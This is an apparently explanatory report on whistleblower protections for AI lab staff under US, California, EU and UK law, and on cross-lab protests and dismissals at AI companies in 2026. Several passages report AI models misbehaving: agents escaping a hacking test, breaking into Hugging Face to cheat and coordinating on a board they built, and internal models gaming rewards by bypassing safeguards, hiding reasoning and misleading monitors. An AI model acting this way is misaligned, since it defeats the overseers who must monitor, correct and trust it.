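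The new majority has already made it easier for employers to punish bad behaviour during a protest. On 23 September it returned to a test of whether the employer punished the misconduct itself or the protected activity. Mondaq's *Workplace Civility* describes this as the majority's first reversal of a union-friendly precedent. Earlier rules had given employees wide latitude for outbursts during a protected complaint, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Reinstates Wright Line Framework for Employee Misconduct During Protected Activity*. A lab can now more easily defend disciplining someone for an insult in a Slack argument about staffing, for example, if it disciplines people for similar insults on other subjects.

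The General Counsel, Crystal Carey, told regional offices in February to prioritise early settlements and to concentrate on workplace rules that are unlawful on their face, such as a ban on discussing wages. A vaguely worded confidentiality policy would be a low priority under those instructions, even if it silences people. The board is also short of money and closed its Memphis office in October to save some, as Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office* reported.

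### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes much closer to addressing the danger that most safety researchers worry about. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, to publish a safety framework and follow it. A separate chapter protects whistleblowers.

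That chapter covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes injury or damage, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

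A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The model must contribute to the danger by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to wait for anyone to be hurt. The threshold is high enough to exclude a likely cyberattack that would injure 30 people and cause $400 million of damage.

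The employee may also report that the company has broken the transparency part of the law, and these reports have no casualty threshold. A large lab must comply with its own published framework, so a safety tester could report that it had skipped a test it promised to run. She could also report that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk. This protection is probably more useful in practice, because a skipped test is much easier to prove than a future disaster.

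The law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect a report to a journalist or a post on social media.

If a company punishes an employee for her report, she can sue. She must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider how the company's action might frighten her colleagues. Such an order could have helped the two Amazon designers who waited seventeen months for a settlement. But a temporary order does not prevent discipline for unrelated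 conduct, which is the reason companies have usually given.

### The anonymous channel and the board

Each large lab must let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of those people of wrongdoing, the lab need not share it with that person.

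In the model from the first section, most legal protection lowers q and L, the chance of retaliation and the loss it causes. The quarterly report could also raise p, the chance of changing a decision, because it brings the concern to lab leadership even if a middle manager would rather suppress it. At some companies, this may be the first time directors regularly see what safety staff are reporting.

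A report may still reach the directors too late. A tester who reports a danger on 10 January should have an update by about 10 February, but the directors might not see her report until the end of March. The lab could release the model in the meantime, since the law does not require it to pause a launch during an investigation. The directors also do not have to discuss the report or record a decision on it.

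Enforcement of the reporting channel is also weak. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the safety framework. These penalties do not cover a badly run reporting channel, so employees will probably have to challenge one themselves.

### Who falls outside SB 53

The new chapter covers only employees who are responsible for assessing risks from dangerous capabilities. It leaves out independent contractors, as well as an engineer who finds such a capability while fixing a billing system. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, shared some of that disappointment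 but credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

Other California employees can use an older section of the state's labour code, 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 makes that section more useful because a large lab now breaks the law when it departs from its published framework. A billing engineer could therefore be protected if she reported that the lab had skipped a test its framework requires. The section would not protect her for reporting a danger that didn't involve breaking a rule.

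The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many serious harms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the discrimination. Whoever is right, child safety does not fit the three kinds of catastrophe in SB 53.

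SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so an employee who objects to a lawful Pentagon contract cannot rely on it. The law leaves staff with that kind of concern in much the same position as during Project Maven.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue in federal court if the department did not act. She could get her job back with double her lost pay,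 and no contract could take those rights away.

Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far because it would protect a warning about a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody had broken a law. They campaign for such protection, and Koch founded AIWI. Federal law has long used the same standard for government employees, and the courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

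They illustrate the gap with the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. A warning about such a break-in might not have met SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The bill may be a little narrower than its supporters suggest. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a summary from Senator Chris Coons' office, refers to "failures to respond" to substantial dangers. A lab that had reviewed a warning and disagreed with it could argue that it had responded. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that it had not, but the two sides could argue at length over what was reasonable.

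Twenty-two groups had written to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

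The defence bill was stuck as well. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in early November that the Senate had not begun debating it, because a July vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. If the bill does not pass before the old Congress ends in early January, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

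Congress could also weaken the protection that California staff already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would, for three years, override state rules on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office said the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. The original draft included whistleblower protections. It is uncertain whether the override would apply to SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which is part of California's labour code.

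### European law since August 2026

The European Union has had a general whistleblower directive since 2019. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach.

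Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within about three months, tell the worker who made it what they have done. A worker may also go directly to an authority. She may go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor American labour law offers a comparable route to the press for a concern about a model.

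The directive still covers only reports of breaches of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a researcher in Paris could report that her employer had ignored one. She would find it harder to identify a breach if the company had assessed the risk properly and accepted it. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a concern about weapons usually falls outside its scope as well.

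### Britain and Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

British law protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows one of several kinds of failure. One of these is a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. A worker in London is therefore protected if she warns her employer about a model that breaks no rule, even if she acts alone and the warning has nothing to do with her working conditions. If the company dismisses her for this, the dismissal is automatically unfair, and the compensation has no upper limit. She must meet extra conditions to be protected if she goes to the press. A disclosure also loses protection if making it is a crime, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who works on a classified contract.

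Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The section became important in October 2026, when Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had left Google DeepMind over its military work, published a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports his objection that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exception for protected disclosures. Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

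Section 43J voids only part of such a clause. A former researcher could tell a regulator that a model endangered people, but the clause might still apply if she told a newspaper that Google's military contracts were shameful, because that is an opinion. Few people can tell in advance whether a court would protect what they said. One employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause would serve "to basically intimidate people", and dozens of colleagues joined a discussion about it.

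On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later Google said it had removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires. IBTimes UK notes that existing contracts did not change. Current staff therefore have only the executive's statement to rely on. Like OpenAI in 2024, Google gave up a power over former staff soon after the press reported on it.

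### What the labs' own policies offer

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy of the four large labs. The first section described how concerns raised under it go from the Compliance team to the board's safety committee.

Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was rewritten in February 2026. The versions in force from October 2024 until then let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy. That executive had to update the board on substantial cases, and reports about the executive could go to a director instead. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The reporting route was only for breaches, so a researcher who thought the policy itself was too weak would have had to use another one.

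Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta mainly rely on their parent companies' general codes of conduct, which cover bribery and harassment as well as AI. Both parent companies are publicly traded, so American law requires their boards' audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Accountants at Meta have had a legal right to complain this way since the company, then called Facebook, listed its shares in 2012, but its safety researchers got something similar only with SB 53.

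| Lab | Who receives a report | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance, or an anonymous line that Compliance manages | Compliance may refer it to the safety committee |
| Anthropic (policy of 2024) | The executive in charge of the scaling policy | Updates on substantial cases, or a director if the executive is accused |
| Google DeepMind | Managers, human resources, Google's ethics staff or a helpline | Audit committee, for accounting complaints |
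| Meta | Managers, human resources, compliance staff or a speak-up line | Audit committee, for accounting complaints |

SB 53 now also requires the quarterly report to directors for covered employees at all four companies. The law probably does little for Google DeepMind's researchers in London, because California's labour code mainly covers people who work in California.

### Grades, awareness and use

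Independent assessments have mostly graded documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2025 AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's other grades depend on which document the graders read. Its safety framework scored poorly for speak-up culture in 2025, whereas AIWI praised its expanded reporting policy in 2026. Whatever the reason for OpenAI's three dismissals that year, a good grade for a policy does not measure how safe staff feel using it.

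A survey would be a better measure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys that show staff know the reporting channels and are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but it does not require them to run such a survey or publish the results. Meta refused to sign. Unlike an internal survey, the survey that AIWI and Coventry University designed for staff at six labs would let outsiders compare companies.

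SB 53 should at least improve awareness among the people it covers. Labs must either post a workplace notice of covered employees' rights or send each of them a notice every year and get an acknowledgement. A lab that sends notices will know how many people have confirmed receipt. Labs need not notify employees outside the covered group, although those employees are the most likely to be unsure of their rights.

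None of the four labs is known to publish how many safety reports its channels receive, how long it takes to answer them or how often a report changes a decision. A count alone would be hard to interpret, since a year with no reports could mean that staff had no concerns or that they did not trust the channel. Outsiders would learn much more from figures on how many reports reached the board and what happened next. From 2027 California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary, with names removed, of the reports that covered employees send to the state, but the law requires no public count of the reports that stay inside a lab.

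## Joint letters and public resignations across the labs in 2026

A lab's reporting channel handles individual workers' concerns within that company, but the best-known staff protests of 2026 involved people from several labs, because those involved thought no lab would hold back if its rivals did not. Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter about military use in early spring. In July, more than 1,200 people from four companies signed another about the speed of AI development, and in September one researcher's resignation led staff at several labs to ask for a pause. By then the heads of the labs were also calling for a slower pace, so it is hard to tell how much of what they promised was due to their staff.

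### The letter on surveillance and autonomous weapons

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that kept its Claude models from running autonomous weapons or spying on American citizens. The US Defense Department then turned to Google and OpenAI. Staff at both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let their models be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for killing without human oversight.

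Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees had signed the joint letter when The Decoder published *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. By 4 March, 957 people had signed, according to 김's *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (2026). Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* explains that former employees could also sign and that the organisers checked each signature against a company email address. More than 100 people who work on AI at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

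The signatories wrote that officials were making each lab afraid that the other would give in, and that this worked only while neither knew where the other stood. If so, a public letter could help, but only if a lab would rather refuse alongside its rival than sign alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lab gets 10 if both refuse and 4 if both sign, and that a lab gets 0 if it refuses while its rival signs. A lab that trusts its rival to refuse will also refuse if signing alone is worth 8, but if signing alone is worth 12, it will sign whatever it knows about its rival.

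The events that followed look more like the second case. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI knew that Anthropic had refused. Altman had told staff that the contract would contain the same safeguards Anthropic wanted, so on his account OpenAI had not given up the principle. Critics replied that the agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

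OpenAI later added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance to its policy, which met part of one of the letter's demands. 김 links the change to a wider public controversy, so the letter deserves only part of the credit. Google later signed a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose, according to Clubic. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts opposing the deal from inside the company and making his case over lunch to Dean, the chief scientist. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, but the contract still went ahead.

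### The Hugging Face breach

The March letter was about what a customer might do with a model, but in July 2026 an accident at OpenAI moved the argument to the models themselves. The company was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The agents, meaning copies of the models that act on their own, coordinated through a message board they had built, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

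From July, researchers who feared losing control of a model could point to a real break-in at another company instead of arguing only from small experiments and theory. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast, nine people told Isaac and Conger of the New York Times (*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, printed at greater length in The Irish Times).

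### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automate more of AI research, their abilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. The signatories wrote that society might need more time, but that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces the text.

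The statement therefore asked for the means to slow down if needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it did not call for a stop or a pause. It also asked nothing of the companies.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by 30 July. Dividing an early count of 1,095 by LinkedIn headcounts, thezvi estimated that 4% of staff at the labs had signed, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, but the share is probably about as small as the 5% of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter.

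Many of the signatories were very senior. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

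### Is a letter that management endorses pressure?

"Pacing the Frontier" put very little pressure on the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to do anything they would not otherwise have done, because they had asked for much the same in June. Amodei had called for binding regulation. Altman and Pachocki had proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported.

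Signing was also safe. The chance of retaliation (q in the model from the first section) must have been close to zero for an Anthropic employee whose chief executive had signed the same letter. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how much staff would risk. Joshua Achiam, who in 2024 had objected to the Right to Warn letter because it might destroy trust between colleagues, signed this one, which did not require him to take sides against an employer.

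Some critics see the leaders' support as a way to avoid responsibility. An executive who signs a request for government tools can keep training models until the government produces them. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) complains that the industry's letters leave out the companies' own power. Axios noted in August that the companies had settled on "pacing", a milder word than "pause", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

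The letter is easier to defend as pressure on Washington. If each lab does better by continuing development whatever its rivals do, the labs will not keep their promises to one another without an outside enforcer. Officials will find it harder to dismiss a request from four competitors, with executives among the signatories, than one from junior researchers. The letter also put the executives on record. A researcher at Anthropic could now cite Amodei's signature when arguing with him about the next training run, though he could easily answer her because he had promised nothing specific.

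OpenAI took part in drafting the letter, and without the earlier drafts outsiders can't tell whether the organisers first demanded a pause and then softened that demand to win the company's support. If they did, a letter that began as pressure on OpenAI became a statement the company agreed with.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, in a post on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for caution, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

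Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was behaving responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit their fears in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had never taken the danger to heart, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers at the labs to use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a translation of the post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

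He left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest only after six, so he gave up all of his equity there. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he called both companies reckless, so it is hard to see how his post could have served that financial interest.

Coxon's resignation is also limited as evidence, because he told Mills in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was predicting the company's behaviour from close knowledge of the people in it and had no hidden incident to disclose, so none of the whistleblower laws discussed in the previous section fits such a warning well.

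Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He was giving his own view, not the company's. He was still in his post in November, so a well-known researcher at Anthropic could agree with a public attack on his employer and keep his job. At OpenAI, three less senior safety researchers lost their jobs in October in disputed circumstances.

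What Coxon had written did not surprise his colleagues. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat that The New York Times saw. Another was glad that he had "[taken] the group chat public". Each of them now knew that the others had read it and had seen how the public reacted. Mills reported that it received more than 115 million views within two days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch, then at Google DeepMind, made public statements of their own that week.

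Anthropic lost a critic when Coxon resigned, but several people who stayed became more outspoken. This runs against Hirschman's fear that an organisation loses its critics when leaving is easy. The effect probably depended on Coxon leaving publicly. If he had moved quietly to another lab, as many researchers do, his colleagues would have learned nothing about how the public would respond to their concerns.

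### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. It aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told people considering resigning that they should also ask how they could use their leverage by staying. AI researchers disagree about whether to stay or resign.

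The New York Times, in the version carried by The Irish Times, gives no membership figure, so it is unclear whether the coalition has a dozen members or several hundred. A dozen people can advise colleagues and draft letters, but only a much larger group, or one with several people a lab could not replace, could make a threat like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The coalition is not known to have sought union recognition.

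Its second aim has a practical use. California now requires large labs to follow safety frameworks, and a coalition that tracked those frameworks could tell members which broken commitments they may lawfully report, and to whom.

### From the breach to the September pledges

Several people and institutions were already pressing for a slower pace when Coxon resigned, as the order of events shows.

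| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and staff from several labs meet to discuss it |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" appears |
| August | OpenAI pauses parts of its work on Astra, its next model |
| 4 September | State lawmakers ask the labs to agree on a slower pace |
| 6 September | Pachocki warns against racing |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and staff then urge executives to pause |
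| The same week | Altman tells staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and the pledges on outside evaluators follow |

OpenAI paused Astra in August when it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. The same month, Anthropic said its own models required no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

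On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Two days later, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

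After Coxon's post, workers at several companies asked their top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Six people told Isaac and Conger about such appeals. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed.

In his 3,800-word essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that the labs must improve their models more slowly, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. The news agency ANI reported that month that Amodei had proposed three steps: external evaluators working inside the labs, coordination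 within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

### How far staff pressure explains the pledges

The timing suggests that staff pressure had some influence. Amodei published four days after one of his researchers had resigned in front of a worldwide audience, and while employees were appealing to executives directly. Labs compete for a few thousand people, and a chief executive who seemed indifferent that week would have risked losing some of them. Altman's remarks at the staff meeting are the clearest sign that at least one leader felt he owed employees an answer.

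But the leaders did not promise what employees had asked for, which was to stop development until safeguards were ready. Altman offered to slow down if his rivals did, and in the essay Amodei ruled out a halt. Both men had taken similar positions in June, before the breach and long before Coxon's post. The commitment to let in outside evaluators was more concrete, but it did not restrict training either.

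The other pressures were also strong. The break-in at Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI and given outsiders a reason to demand inspection. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, from opposite ends of American politics, were among the members of Congress who called for investigations and regulation. The White House pushed the other way, with President Trump calling the talk of a slowdown a "hoax". A lab may hope that admitting evaluators it has chosen will keep a regulator from imposing others.

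Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. An outside evaluator would help reassure governments with little effect on growth, whereas a pause would damage the growth that investors were paying for. Executives also feared that agreeing with rivals to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together. The fear may be genuine, but it also gave them a respectable reason to wait for the government. In its *Statement* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future urged the public to take the danger seriously without trusting the executives.

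Staff pressure most likely affected when the leaders spoke and how urgently, more than what they promised. Drafts of Amodei's essay from before 8 September would help settle this. If they already contained the pledge on evaluators, Coxon and his colleagues at most led him to make it sooner.

The pledges also depend on the companies' goodwill. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that the heads of leading AI companies promised at the White House at the end of September to "self-police". The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

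### The November reports on unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Dozens of outlets repeated the story within days without independently confirming it.

The sources described two technical problems. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks, and more capable models get better at earning those rewards by cheating, even when that means bypassing a safeguard. The second is that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that some internal models had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Balesni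 had tried to raise this danger at OpenAI that summer.

Retellings differ on who disagrees with whom. The New Voice of Ukraine describes a dispute between researchers and executives. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the insiders themselves are divided, with some thinking the problems can be fixed and others wanting all training of new models to stop. Both divisions can exist at once. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and might put profit first, but a chief executive who continues training new models can find respected researchers in his own company who agree with him.

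The public record does not suggest that the leaders were unaware. OpenAI had said on 18 November that it had temporarily stopped some training and delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. Four days later, an essay by Pachocki called for common limits across the industry, beyond which progress would depend on how well the labs understood their models. Altman praised the essay. OpenAI had again asked for a limit that it would accept along with everyone else, and no binding agreement followed.

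OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic's publicly traded shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning of the report, but whether the report contributed to the fall is unknown.

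Outsiders cannot check any of the staff claims, because the models are secret and the speakers are anonymous. Some of the people Axios spoke to did not work at the two companies, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, but SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to a reporter.

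## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. It has not said publicly what the information was. In November, insiders anonymously described unreleased models to Axios, and the dismissals had given those at OpenAI a reason to be careful.

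### What the three worked on

Balesni and Korbak led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought before joining OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. At OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach. The company had asked METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, to examine the breach independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that a letter the three later wrote credits Wang with coining "pacing", the word used in July's cross-lab statement.

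OpenAI's managers disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, Hindustan Times reports, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

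Balesni was also in touch with Greenblatt about the outside proposal against designs that hide a model's reasoning. Greenblatt had drafted the proposal, and Balesni had posted it in Slack that summer. Balesni says he later sent Greenblatt the version that he and his colleagues had written, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. So Greenblatt was helping to investigate OpenAI's agents while campaigning about how companies should design their models, and he was talking to OpenAI staff about both.

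The three had also spoken frankly in public. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduces some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". Broadly, such a model repeats some of its calculations internally without writing out the steps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article "confused". A week later the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how such changes would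 affect oversight of its agents, and why it had released a model it acknowledged would be harder to monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling Greenblatt about the internal designs of its models. On the phones, security officers found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to auto-delete. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, but that is also the day the news broke, so the meetings may have been slightly earlier.

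### Claim and counterclaim

OpenAI has mostly described the misconduct in general terms. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once. Its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express prints in full, referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, the company did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. The three say they never received a written explanation. They know of the charges only from what OpenAI told them in person.

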